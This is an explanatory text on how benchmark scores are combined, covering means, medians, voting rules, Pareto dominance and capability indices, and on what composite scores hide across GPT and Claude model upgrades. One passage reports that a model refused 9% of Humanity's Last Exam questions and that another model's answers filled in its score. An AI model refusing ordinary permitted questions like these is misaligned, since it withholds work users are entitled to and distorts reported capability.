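Outsiders often can't tell which of the two has happened. Lin and Lin's collection of developers' published results covers 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks, but contains only 10.3% of the possible scores. Many of the gaps are innocent, since developers have little reason to run every benchmark and some benchmarks may not have existed when a model came out. Others could be poor results that a developer left out. A single organization, Artificial Analysis, runs all 14 benchmarks in another collection, and developers don't decide which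 of those results to publish. That collection contains 64.2% of its possible scores.

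## Medians, ranks and other ways to combine scores

Researchers have proposed many other formulas for combining scores, which might reveal losses that an arithmetic mean hides. Some of them would have shown a reader that there was a problem with Gemma's math training, but each one misses some losses too.

### Five summaries of the same scores

The median change is the middle value when the changes are sorted, or the average of the two middle values if their number is even. The share improved is the fraction of benchmarks whose score rose, and the worst change is the largest fall. The geometric mean multiplies the m scores together and takes the m-th root:

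geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₘ)^(1/m)

The table applies these measures to the five models trained by Cheng and colleagues, each compared with the model its run started from.

| Run | Mean change | Median change | Improved | Worst change | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, RL on math | +1.2 | −0.75 | 7 of 18 | −8.4 | +4% |
| Qwen, RL on math | +5.3 | +4.55 | 12 of 18 | −8.4 | +21% |
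| Qwen, RL on math and code | +9.0 | +7.3 | 12 of 18 | −10.3 | +33% |
| Qwen, SFT on math | −6.6 | −8.75 | 8 of 18 | −49.5 | −100% |
| Gemma, SFT on math | −19.7 | −18.6 | 2 of 18 | −61.2 | −100% |

The mean and the median have different signs only in the first row. Gemma's 26.3-point gain on CoQA pulls up the mean but affects the median no more than any other gain would, so the median is a useful warning here.

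The median hides large losses in the same way. Gemma's score on MC-TACO fell from 76.5 to 68.1. If it had fallen to zero, the median change would still be −0.75, and 7 of the 18 scores would still have improved. The mean change would have dropped to −2.6, so the mean would have been the better warning in this case. In a suite of 18, eight scores can fall to zero while the median change stays positive.

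The median change also differs from the change in the median score. Gemma's median score fell by 1.35 points, from 38.65 to 37.3. The two figures are always equal with the arithmetic mean, so a paper that switches to medians has to state which one it reports.

The share of benchmarks improved counts Gemma's 0.3-point gain on LiveCodeBench the same as its gain on CoQA. Four of Gemma's changes were no larger than one point. If chance had reversed some of them, the number of improved benchmarks could have been anywhere from 6 to 10.

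The first two runs have the same worst change, −8.4. Gemma's was on common sense about time and Qwen's was on refusing harmful requests, a loss most developers would consider more serious. This number also leaves out Gemma's ten smaller losses.

### Geometric and harmonic means

With a geometric mean, doubling one score cancels halving another, which suits quantities that differ greatly in size. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses it to combine the energy that models consume on seven benchmarks. LiveCodeBench accounted for 27–36% of the variation between setups in a sum of the raw energy, while each benchmark accounted for 9–20% with the geometric mean. Changing the number of items in a benchmark multiplies every model's energy by the same factor, so it doesn't affect how models compare on the geometric mean. The study uses an arithmetic mean for accuracy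 scores.

A geometric mean suits accuracy less well. A rise from 1 to 2 counts as a doubling, while a rise from 98 to 99 counts as about 1%, even though it halves the errors. Gemma's score on DELTA, a coding test, rose from 9.6 to 13.9. That 4.3-point gain, a 45% increase, counts nearly as much as the 26.3-point gain on CoQA, a 50% increase. Without these two tests, Gemma's geometric mean would have fallen by 0.7%.

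A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero. The two SFT models scored zero on HaluEval and Science, probably because of formatting failures, so their geometric means are zero regardless of their scores on the other 16 tests. Replacing the zeros with a small number avoids this, but the result then depends on the number chosen. Using 1 instead of 0.1 for the two zeros makes the result 29% higher.

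The harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, gives low scores even more weight. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for work with long texts, uses it to keep a model with one serious weakness from ranking too high. Scores of 90, 90 and 30 have an arithmetic mean of 70 and a harmonic mean of 54. (The paper prints 50.6, but 3 / (1/90 + 1/90 + 1/30) is 54.)

However, the harmonic mean gives more weight to low scores, which aren't necessarily losses. Gemma's harmonic mean rose by 7%, more than either of the other means, and about four fifths of the increase came from DELTA. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for small models that handle images and text, notes that a score's effective weight in the harmonic mean is proportional to 1/s², where s is the score. A point lost at 70 therefore counts about a forty-ninth as much as a point gained at 10. Most of Gemma's larger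 losses were on tests where it had scored well.

*ATLAS* and *PRISM-VLM* both found that the choice of mean hardly affects rankings. None of the 26 models in *ATLAS* moved more than three places when an arithmetic or geometric mean replaced the harmonic one. In *PRISM-VLM*, the rank correlation stayed at 0.94 or higher, even with models ranked by their lowest score. Like the correlations between benchmarks, these results are reassuring for a leaderboard of very different models but provide little evidence about a single training run.

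### Averages of relative gains

Huan and colleagues designed a formula specifically to measure whether gains in math carry over to other skills. Their Transferability Index first takes the relative gain on each benchmark and averages these within a group:

relative gain of a group = average of (after − before) / before

It then divides the gain of another group by the gain in math:

Transferability Index = 100 × (relative gain of the other group) / (relative gain in math)

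There is one index for other reasoning and one for tasks that need little reasoning, and a value above zero counts as positive transfer. It is reasonable to ask how much other skills improve for a given improvement in math, but this formula answers the question badly. These are the results for tasks that need little reasoning:

| Training | Gain in math | Gain on these tasks | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
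| RL | +176% | +52% | +29.3 |
| SFT on long solutions | +157% | −65% | −41.2 |
| SFT on short solutions | +18% | −45% | −250.2 |

The RL model's CoQA score rose by 182%, from 10.0 to 28.2, while the other three scores in the group rose by 9%, 1% and 14%. CoQA accounts for 88% of the group's gain, and without CoQA the index would be 4.6 instead of 29.3.

In the two SFT rows, the model trained on short solutions lost less than the one trained on long solutions, but its index is six times as negative because its math scores had barely improved, which made the denominator small.

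The same small denominator produced an index of +741.5 for this model on other reasoning. The model's score fell on LiveCodeBench and on HEAD-QA, the test of healthcare questions, and rose slightly on GPQA. On ACPBench, the planning test, it rose from 10.7 to 69.3, a relative gain of 548%. Without ACPBench, the index would be about −25. If the starting score on ACPBench were 54.3, as Cheng and colleagues measured for the same untrained model, the index would be about 20.

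Two of the printed values are also wrong. For other reasoning, Huan and colleagues report an index of 79.6 for the RL model and 68.6 for the SFT model, which was trained on long solutions. Recalculating the index from their scores gives 83.9 and 85.7, which puts the SFT model slightly ahead. The index can also be positive when all scores fall. If math scores fell by 10% and the others by 20%, it would be +200.

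Averages of relative gains are biased upward. If one score rises from 10 to 20 and another falls from 20 to 10, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average to +25%, even though the two scores have only traded places. *Prompt2Skill* (2026) reports an average relative improvement of 36.1% over 19 model-benchmark pairs. It warns that a pair with a low starting score can contribute a large relative change, and that the 36.1% is not a gain in percentage points.

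### Benchmarks as voters

Another approach uses the models' ranks on each benchmark instead of their scores. It treats benchmarks as voters and models as candidates, and so draws on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

A model's win rate on a benchmark is the share of other models it beats there, and its mean win rate is the average of these rates over all benchmarks. The Borda count gives the last of n models on a benchmark 0 points, the next 1, and so on up to n − 1 for the first, then adds up each model's points across benchmarks. If there are no ties, a model's points on a benchmark equal the number of models it beats there, so both rules rank the models in the same order.

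Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, questioned whether a high score on one task should make up for a low one on another. They re-ranked the systems on SuperGLUE and its predecessor, GLUE, under several voting rules. On SuperGLUE, three of the five rules produced a different winner from the arithmetic mean. On GLUE, the human baseline rose by up to 13 places. Some papers now report both kinds of result, such as *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), which gives average rank and average accuracy. Its model leads the other Italian ones on both.

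Win rates depend on which other models are in the comparison. When only the two versions of Gemma are compared, the version before RL wins on 61% of the benchmarks and the version after RL on 39%. If we add the other five models from the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the two versions' mean win rates are 65% and 62.5%. Gemma's scores are the same in both comparisons, but its 11 losses after RL seem to matter much less in the second.

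An added model can even change the order of the others. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with nine tasks. Each row lists the models from best to worst:

| Number of tasks | Three models | With D added |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Without D, A and B tie with ten wins each and C has seven. Adding D gives B 19 wins and A 16, so B ranks first, although A still beats B on six of the nine tasks. (The paper prints 17 wins for A, which doesn't change the order.)

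Comparing the models two at a time avoids this problem but produces a cycle. A beats B on six of the nine tasks, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five, so no ranking can agree with all three results.

Economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every rule for combining rankings of at least three candidates has some such defect. No rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent order while also meeting three other conditions. If A ranks above B on every task, A must rank above B overall. The overall order of A and B must depend only on how those two are ordered on each task. Finally, no single task may always determine the result.

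The theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, because averages use more information than rankings contain. Adding a model to the leaderboard can't change the order of two existing models' means. But averaging treats a point on one benchmark as equal to a point on any other, which voting rules avoid.

### When the votes give a consistent ranking

Arrow's theorem assumes a rule that must work for every possible set of rankings, but real rankings are usually more orderly. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examines three patterns that guarantee a consistent majority ranking. In the first, the models can be placed on a line, for example from small to large, so that each voter has a favorite point and likes models less the further they are from it in either direction. In the second, any group of models can be split into two parts so that every voter ranks one part entirely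 above the other. In the third, any two voters disagree about at most one pair of models. The first two guarantees also require an odd number of voters.

Gordienko and colleagues treated different measures of performance, such as accuracy, speed and answer length, as voters on each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. On formal logic, these three measures produced a cycle: GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. The researchers found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

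Cycles were much less common in a typical comparison. The majority ranking was consistent in 94% of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures. At least one of the three patterns held on all 57 subjects in 46.5% of them. The patterns were most common when all the voters were variants of accuracy. With one accuracy measure plus speed and length, the ranking was consistent only 81% of the time.

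When none of the patterns holds, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking the majority ranking directly. If it contains a cycle, a developer can look for a model that beats all the others or, if there is none, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. This is useful for choosing among several checkpoints, but not for a single comparison before and after training, where a cycle is impossible and the majority vote only shows whether more benchmarks rose than fell.

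Zhang and Hardt found that suites whose tasks rank models more differently have less stable overall rankings. For suites that average scores, they simulated replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their order, so it works like reducing the task's weight. They then searched for the mix of replacements that changed the overall ranking the most.

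Across the suites, disagreement between tasks had a correlation of 0.96 with instability. The largest move by any model was 33% of the length of the ranking in SuperGLUE, where the tasks mostly agree, and 86% in the Open LLM Leaderboard, where they often disagree. These are worst cases, in which the search could randomize nearly all of a task's answers. But even when at least half of the answers had to stay unchanged, a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard moved by 45% of the ranking's length. The weights therefore matter most when the benchmarks disagree, as they do when training raises some scores and lowers others.

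### How many tests it takes to reach first place

One clear advantage of voting rules is that a few very large gains can't decide the result so easily. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to first place. They assumed that training on a task raises the model's score on it to 100% and leaves all other scores unchanged.

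Under the arithmetic mean, the best strategy is to pick the tasks with the most room for improvement. Suppose a model scores 40 on each of 24 tasks and the leader averages 60. The model needs 24 × 20 = 480 more points to match the leader. Raising one task's score to 100 adds 60 points, so eight tasks are enough. Under mean win rate, a perfect score on a task earns no more than narrowly beating the best rival, so the model has to improve on many more tasks.

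They repeated the calculation for every model on two leaderboards. BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 difficult reasoning tasks, had results for 4,507 models, and MMLU had results for 22. The table shows how many tasks the median model needs.

| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) | MMLU (57 subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13 | 16 |
| Median score | 12 | 23 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 29 |
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |

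Mean win rate is the hardest rule to manipulate on both leaderboards. On BIG-Bench Hard, the median is no harder to manipulate than the mean, because a model can get a high median by scoring well on only about half of the tasks.

Gordienko and colleagues assume in their calculation that training on some tasks never lowers scores on others, but they acknowledge that it can. Such losses would make first place harder to reach. Mean win rate also doesn't reflect how much a score drops. If no rival scores between 40 and 80 on a benchmark, a model's score can fall from 79 to 41 without changing its win rate.

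Stanford's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* adopted mean win rate because its tests use different scoring rules. In 2025 its developers chose the mean score for a new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, because win rates depend on which models are included and are sensitive to small differences in scores.

### Why a better formula can't solve the problem

A formula can hide a loss if its result rises whenever one score rises and the others stay the same, and if very small changes in the scores cause only very small changes in the result. When the math score rises by 10 points, the result rises too. A small enough drop in the code score then lowers the result by less than that gain, so the result is still higher than before, although the model got worse at code.

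This argument applies to the arithmetic mean with any positive weights, and to the geometric and harmonic means as long as no score is zero. These means differ only in how large a loss a given gain can offset. The argument doesn't apply to the median, the share improved or the worst change, because some gains don't raise them. For the same reason, these measures miss many changes in the scores.

The only way to reward every gain without letting gains offset losses is to put losses strictly first. One version subtracts the losses from the gains after multiplying them by a penalty K:

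result = (sum of all gains) − K × (sum of all losses)

With K = 1, this is the mean change times the number of benchmarks. In a suite of 18 benchmarks with scores rounded to a tenth of a point, the smallest possible loss is 0.1, and the other 17 benchmarks can gain at most 1,700 points in total. If the penalty K is above 17,000, no gain can make up for the smallest loss. But this is far too strict in practice, because a model that gained 40 points on 17 benchmarks and lost 0.1 on the last would rank below the untrained one.

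A moderate penalty on losses is more informative. Gemma's gains from RL add up to 49.1 points and its losses to 28.3, so its total turns negative once a lost point counts more than 1.7 times as much as a gained one. For Qwen, that threshold is 3.5 after RL on math and 5.9 after RL on math and code. Someone who counts losses double would therefore reject Gemma's training and accept both of Qwen's.

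### Pareto dominance

Under Pareto dominance, a gain on one benchmark cannot make up for a loss on another. One model dominates another if it scores at least as high on every benchmark and higher on at least one. A developer who follows this rule accepts a training run only if no score falls.

If a trained model dominates its base model, its weighted mean is higher for every choice of positive weights. But if any score fell, a large enough weight on that benchmark would make the weighted mean fall too. Dominance therefore identifies exactly the improvements that people would all agree on, however they weight the benchmarks.

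Such improvements are rare in a suite with many benchmarks. The RL model trained by Huan and colleagues dominates its base model on their twelve benchmarks. On the 18 benchmarks used by Cheng and colleagues, none of the five models they trained dominates its base model or is dominated by it, so the rule cannot rank any of the five pairs. Even Gemma after SFT, which lost an average of 19.7 points, is not dominated by its base model, because it improved on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

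Noise makes a verdict even rarer. Suppose training improves every skill, but each measured score still has a 10% chance of falling. If these chances are independent, the probability that none of 18 scores falls is 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%. Adding more benchmarks helps uncover losses, but it also lowers this probability.

The rule also doesn't rank the two Qwen models trained by RL. The one trained on math and code did better on 15 benchmarks but worse on HEAD-QA (by 0.3 points), ToolUse (2.1) and IFEval (2.9). Most people would probably prefer it, but someone building a program that depends on tool calls might not.

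## What overall scores conceal in released models

Developers of commercial models retire old versions on a published schedule, so companies that build software on them have to switch to newer ones. These companies usually judge a new version by its overall benchmark scores. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT to find out what those scores leave out. In every comparison, the newer version was reliably better at some problems and reliably worse at others, whether the average score rose or fell.

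### Three GPT upgrades

Between July 30 and August 13, 2026, Xu and Wu gave the same 900 problems to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They collected 50 answers per problem from each model, or 135,000 in all. They compared each model with the next, and also compared 5.4 with Sol because some customers skip a version. They changed only the model's name in their requests, as a customer would when upgrading without rewriting any software.

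The problems were 500 questions from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, 100 olympiad problems from the hard part of Omni-MATH, and all 300 prompts in IFBench. Like IFEval, IFBench tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

An item that all three models always solve, or never solve, can't show a change. So Xu and Wu tested the models on 30 items from each of eleven benchmarks and counted the items that at least one model got right between 10% and 90% of the time. In the hard part of Omni-MATH, 70% of the items qualified, compared with 27% in IFEval and 7% in MMLU-Pro, a widely used knowledge test. The three benchmarks they chose therefore probably show more change than a typical benchmark would.

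### How to recognize a reliable change

Xu and Wu counted an item as reliably better or worse only if the share of right answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was too large to put down to chance. They tested for chance with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good at the item.

Suppose one model gets an item right 50 times out of 50 and the next model gets it right 40 times. The probability of a difference that large arising by chance is about 0.001, so the item counts as reliably worse. A drop from 35 right answers to 25 is also 20 percentage points, but its probability is about 0.07, so it doesn't count. Among hundreds of items, some will have low probabilities by luck, so Xu and Wu applied a correction meant to keep false alarms to 5% of the items they flagged.

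An item counted as practically equivalent if the 95% confidence interval for its change lay entirely within 20 points of zero. The remaining items were inconclusive.

They also checked the procedure on shuffled data. For each item, they pooled the 100 answers from two models and randomly split them into two groups of 50, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance. They repeated this 1,000 times for each comparison, and the procedure flagged no items in at least 95% of the shuffles. The correction should nearly guarantee this result when no item has changed, so the check mainly confirms that the procedure works as intended.

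| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in score | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
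| 5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| 5.4 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

From 5.4 to 5.5, the Omni-MATH score rose by 7.3 points, but the newer model was reliably worse on 6 of the 100 problems. Scores rose in six of the nine comparisons, and in each of those six at least 4.4% of the items got reliably worse. With a stricter threshold of 25 points, all nine comparisons still contain reliable losses, though the share on Omni-MATH falls from 6% to 3%.

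From 5.4 to Sol, the mean across the three benchmarks rose by 1.7 points, which hid a drop in the IFBench score. The gain on SuperGPQA was also uneven, at 8.4 points on the questions that the benchmark labels easy, 2.7 on the middle ones and 0.1 on the hard ones.

### When the format causes the loss

Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on IFBench, but nearly all of this loss came from formatting. IFBench has two official scoring methods. Strict scoring checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring runs the same checks after cleaning up surface formatting, for example by removing the asterisks that mark bold text. Under loose scoring, Sol scored only 0.04 points lower than GPT-5.5.

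Xu and Wu's counts show how this happened. Each model wrote 15,000 answers to the IFBench prompts:

| Model | Correct | Format failure | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 9,418 | 945 | 4,635 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9,696 | 771 | 4,528 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9,111 | 1,352 | 4,534 | 3 |

Between 5.5 and Sol, wrong answers rose by only 6, while format failures rose by 581. The loss matters to a customer whose software automatically rejects answers that break the format, but hardly matters to someone who reads the answers themselves. Xu and Wu classified individual items only under strict scoring, so many of the 13.3% of items that got reliably worse may be format failures too.

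Sol solved the 100 Omni-MATH problems less often than GPT-5.5, and formatting can't explain the fall. Out of 5,000 answers, format failures went from 26 to zero, while wrong answers rose from 2,326 to 2,555.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Xu and Wu credit the formal definition to Echterhoff and colleagues (2024), who also proposed a training method to reduce such flips. Yu and colleagues saw 154 negative flips in Qwen3, cases in which it failed a HumanEval problem that it had solved before code training.

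When each model answers an item only once, a negative flip may be bad luck. To measure how often this happens, Xu and Wu drew one of the 50 answers at random for each item and model, which produced 175 negative flips across the nine comparisons. Only 87 were on items that had reliably got worse, and 8 were on items that had reliably improved. More than half of the 202 reliable losses did not appear as negative flips, with 105 showing no change and 10 showing an apparent improvement.

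Scoring only one answer per prompt can also give the wrong average. From 5.4 to Sol, single answers improved on 32 IFBench prompts and got worse on 31, an apparent gain of 0.3 points. When all 50 answers per prompt were counted, the score fell by 2.0 points.

An earlier study, Cacioli's *Beyond the Mean* (2026), used this approach on smaller models whose weights anyone can download. Xu and Wu report that it collected ten answers per item from Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Between 21% and 28% of items changed reliably, compared with 12% to 24% in the GPT upgrades. Using a single answer per item missed 42% of the items that had changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that hadn't.

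That false alarm rate is much higher than the rate for the GPT models, where single answers flipped on 3% of practically equivalent items and 8% of all items without a reliable change. The larger models probably answer more consistently, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different tests and different numbers of answers.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Few people choosing a model have 50 answers per item to look at. They are more likely to see a composite index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories, and each category counts for 25%.

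| Category | Tests and their weights in the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

As with the mean of domain means, the number of tests in a category doesn't affect its weight, but a gain on one test still cancels a loss on another. If a model drops 10 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, the index falls by 1 point. A gain of 6.7 points on AA-Briefcase, a set of business projects, offsets this.

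As in a plain average, each problem in a small test counts for more. CritPt, a physics test with 40 problems, has the same weight as HLE-Diamond, a test of general knowledge and reasoning with 1,000 questions, so one CritPt problem counts as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions.

AA-Briefcase has no natural score from 0 to 100. Artificial Analysis gives each model an Elo rating, the kind of rating chess players have, based partly on comparisons between two models' work. It then converts the rating:

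score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1. A rating of 1,000 becomes 25% and a rating of 1,800 becomes 65%. A divisor smaller than 2,000 would make the same difference in ratings count for more.

Even with well-chosen weights, an overall score can't show where a model is strong or weak. Raschka, who publishes a gallery of models, gives the category scores behind the index for Mistral Large 4. The model scored 40.6 on knowledge work, 31.7 on general questions, 18.9 on coding and 13.0 on science. Its overall score is 26.0, which is not close to any of the four.

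Artificial Analysis also changes which tests the index includes. In June 2026, it removed IFBench, though it still runs the test on new models. A loss like Sol's on IFBench therefore no longer affects the index. In October it removed four more tests and added new ones, so two models' index scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of the index.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

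The research group Epoch AI calculates its Epoch Capabilities Index by estimating a hidden ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, rather than by averaging scores. The method comes from item response theory, which designers of school exams use to compare students who answered different questions. Epoch AI treats each benchmark as a question.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula for the score that model m should get on benchmark b:

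score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

This is the same kind of S-shaped curve that Lin and Lin used, with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) in place of Φ. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the slope.

A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so Ho and colleagues set one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible scores. By June 2026, Epoch AI was using 41 benchmarks.

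This method can place two models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, which a plain average can't do. But it assumes that one number describes each model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption isn't true and chose it because it is simple.

The index can rise even when a model gets worse at code, as an invented example shows. Suppose a math test and a code test both have difficulty 0 and slope 1, and a model with capability 0 scores 50% on each. After more training, it scores 73% on math and 38% on code. No single capability value predicts both scores. Ignoring the small penalty, the best fit is 0.22, which predicts 55.5% on each test. The model's estimated capability has therefore risen by 0.22, and its loss on code appears only as a 17.5-point gap between its predicted and actual scores, which the index doesn't include.

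The curve also gives less weight to losses on easy tests. If the slopes are equal and the predictions are close to the actual scores, a point lost where the model is predicted to score 95% lowers its estimated capability only about a fifth as much as a point lost where it is predicted to score 50%. A plain average already understates losses on easy tests, and the index understates them further.

The gaps between predicted and actual scores show that different developers' models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one general dimension accounts for about half of the variation in benchmark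 scores. A second, much weaker dimension mainly separates Claude models from the rest. The Claude models were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced math.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for math, software engineering and cybersecurity, which show some of what the overall score hides. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering, Fable leads with 167 to Astra's 164.

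### Two models on two scales

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 174 on Epoch's index and GPT-6 Astra scored 169, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11. The two were much further apart on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable and about 21% for Astra.

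The Remote Labor Index is a percentage of projects, so 41.3% is about twice 21%. Epoch AI's scale has an arbitrary zero point, because Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 for convenience. Only differences between Epoch's scores are meaningful, so Fable's 3% higher score doesn't mean it is 3% better, and the 3% can't be compared with the doubling on the Remote Labor Index.

Five points is also a substantial difference. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. On the steep part of an S-shaped curve, that gain could well raise the score on a single test by 20 points. The two results are therefore compatible, but nobody could have worked out the freelance scores from the index alone.

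Astra's score has also changed; it was 166 in Lee's article and 169 in the November newsletter. Epoch AI recalculates every score when new results arrive, which may explain the change. That three-point difference is more than half the gap between Astra and Fable 5.2, so it's safest to compare scores from the same day.

Effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers, can matter just as much. Fable scored 41.3% at high effort. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the model scored 45.3% on FrontierCode 2.0 at high effort and 49.1% at the top setting. If the other models ran at different settings on the Remote Labor Index, that may explain part of the gap.

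Using the same setting doesn't fully solve the problem, because "medium" can mean different amounts of reasoning in different models. Xu and Wu set all three GPT models to medium effort, but on Omni-MATH, GPT-5.4 averaged 7,653 tokens per answer and GPT-5.5 averaged 3,705.

A high index score also doesn't mean a model can do a whole job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

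### Release announcements and independent tests

Announcements of new models tend to start with the best results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls its model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and state of the art in areas from software engineering to science. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The independent results were mixed. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives Astra and Sol the same score on the Intelligence Index, 61, though Astra gained 2 points on a separate index for coding agents. Because the Intelligence Index is a weighted average, any clear gain on one of its tests must have come with losses on others.

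The announcement and the index cover different tests, so this doesn't make OpenAI's results wrong. But someone who read only the announcement would expect a much better model than Sol, while someone who read only the index would see no reason to upgrade. Neither would know where the new model was better and where it was worse.

Different models also ranked first on the two composite indices. Artificial Analysis put Astra 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1, while Epoch AI put Astra 2 points ahead.

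Test conditions account for some differences between headline scores and outside results. OpenAI announced that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize Foundation. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the foundation measured 62.7% with its standard software for running the model and 99.9% with software adapted to the provider. A comparison between Astra and an older model could show a large gain or loss if the two ran in different setups.

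In an article on how benchmarking works, Epoch AI reports that changing only the software around a model moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

A model's overall score sometimes includes answers from a different model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 came first on the Intelligence Index with 64.9, but that score included Claude Opus 4.8's answers to prompts Fable had refused. Fable refused 9% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions. Its standing dropped significantly in tests that counted refusals as failures. The combined score is fair to customers who use both models together, but it hides the refusals from anyone who uses Fable alone.

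Anthropic's release table for Fable 5.2 compares it with four other models on fourteen benchmarks. The largest gains over Fable 5.1 were on long, unsupervised tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, for example, the score rose from 17.9% to 41.3%. Vonk points out two benchmarks where another model came first. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, while Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%. On AA-Briefcase, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5, which costs half as much, had an Elo rating of 1,800 to Fable's 1,785.

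The Briefcase result would hardly affect a composite index. By Artificial Analysis' formula, 15 Elo points are worth 0.75 points on the test and about 0.1 points on the Intelligence Index. The result matters more to a customer who wants a model for that kind of work and could pay half the price.

Vonk also notes that the cybersecurity and biology results in the Fable column belong to Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards. Most customers can't use that version, so those rows don't measure the performance they will get.

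Companies can also leave tests out of their announcements. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable work, so readers can't tell from the announcement whether Astra improved on it.

### What outside tests can't explain

Xu and Wu show that Sol is worse than GPT-5.5 on particular items, but we can't tell from their data which change in training caused this. Two released versions may differ in pretraining data, RL tasks, rewards, size and safety training all at once, and developers publish few of these details.

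Nobody outside OpenAI can determine what caused Sol's IFBench result, because only OpenAI can test the model before and after a training run. Cheng and colleagues did this with Qwen, so they could attribute its 6.6-point loss on IFEval to RL on math. Too much training on math or code could also have made Sol worse at following format instructions, but a change in its default writing style would produce the same scores, and so could many other changes.

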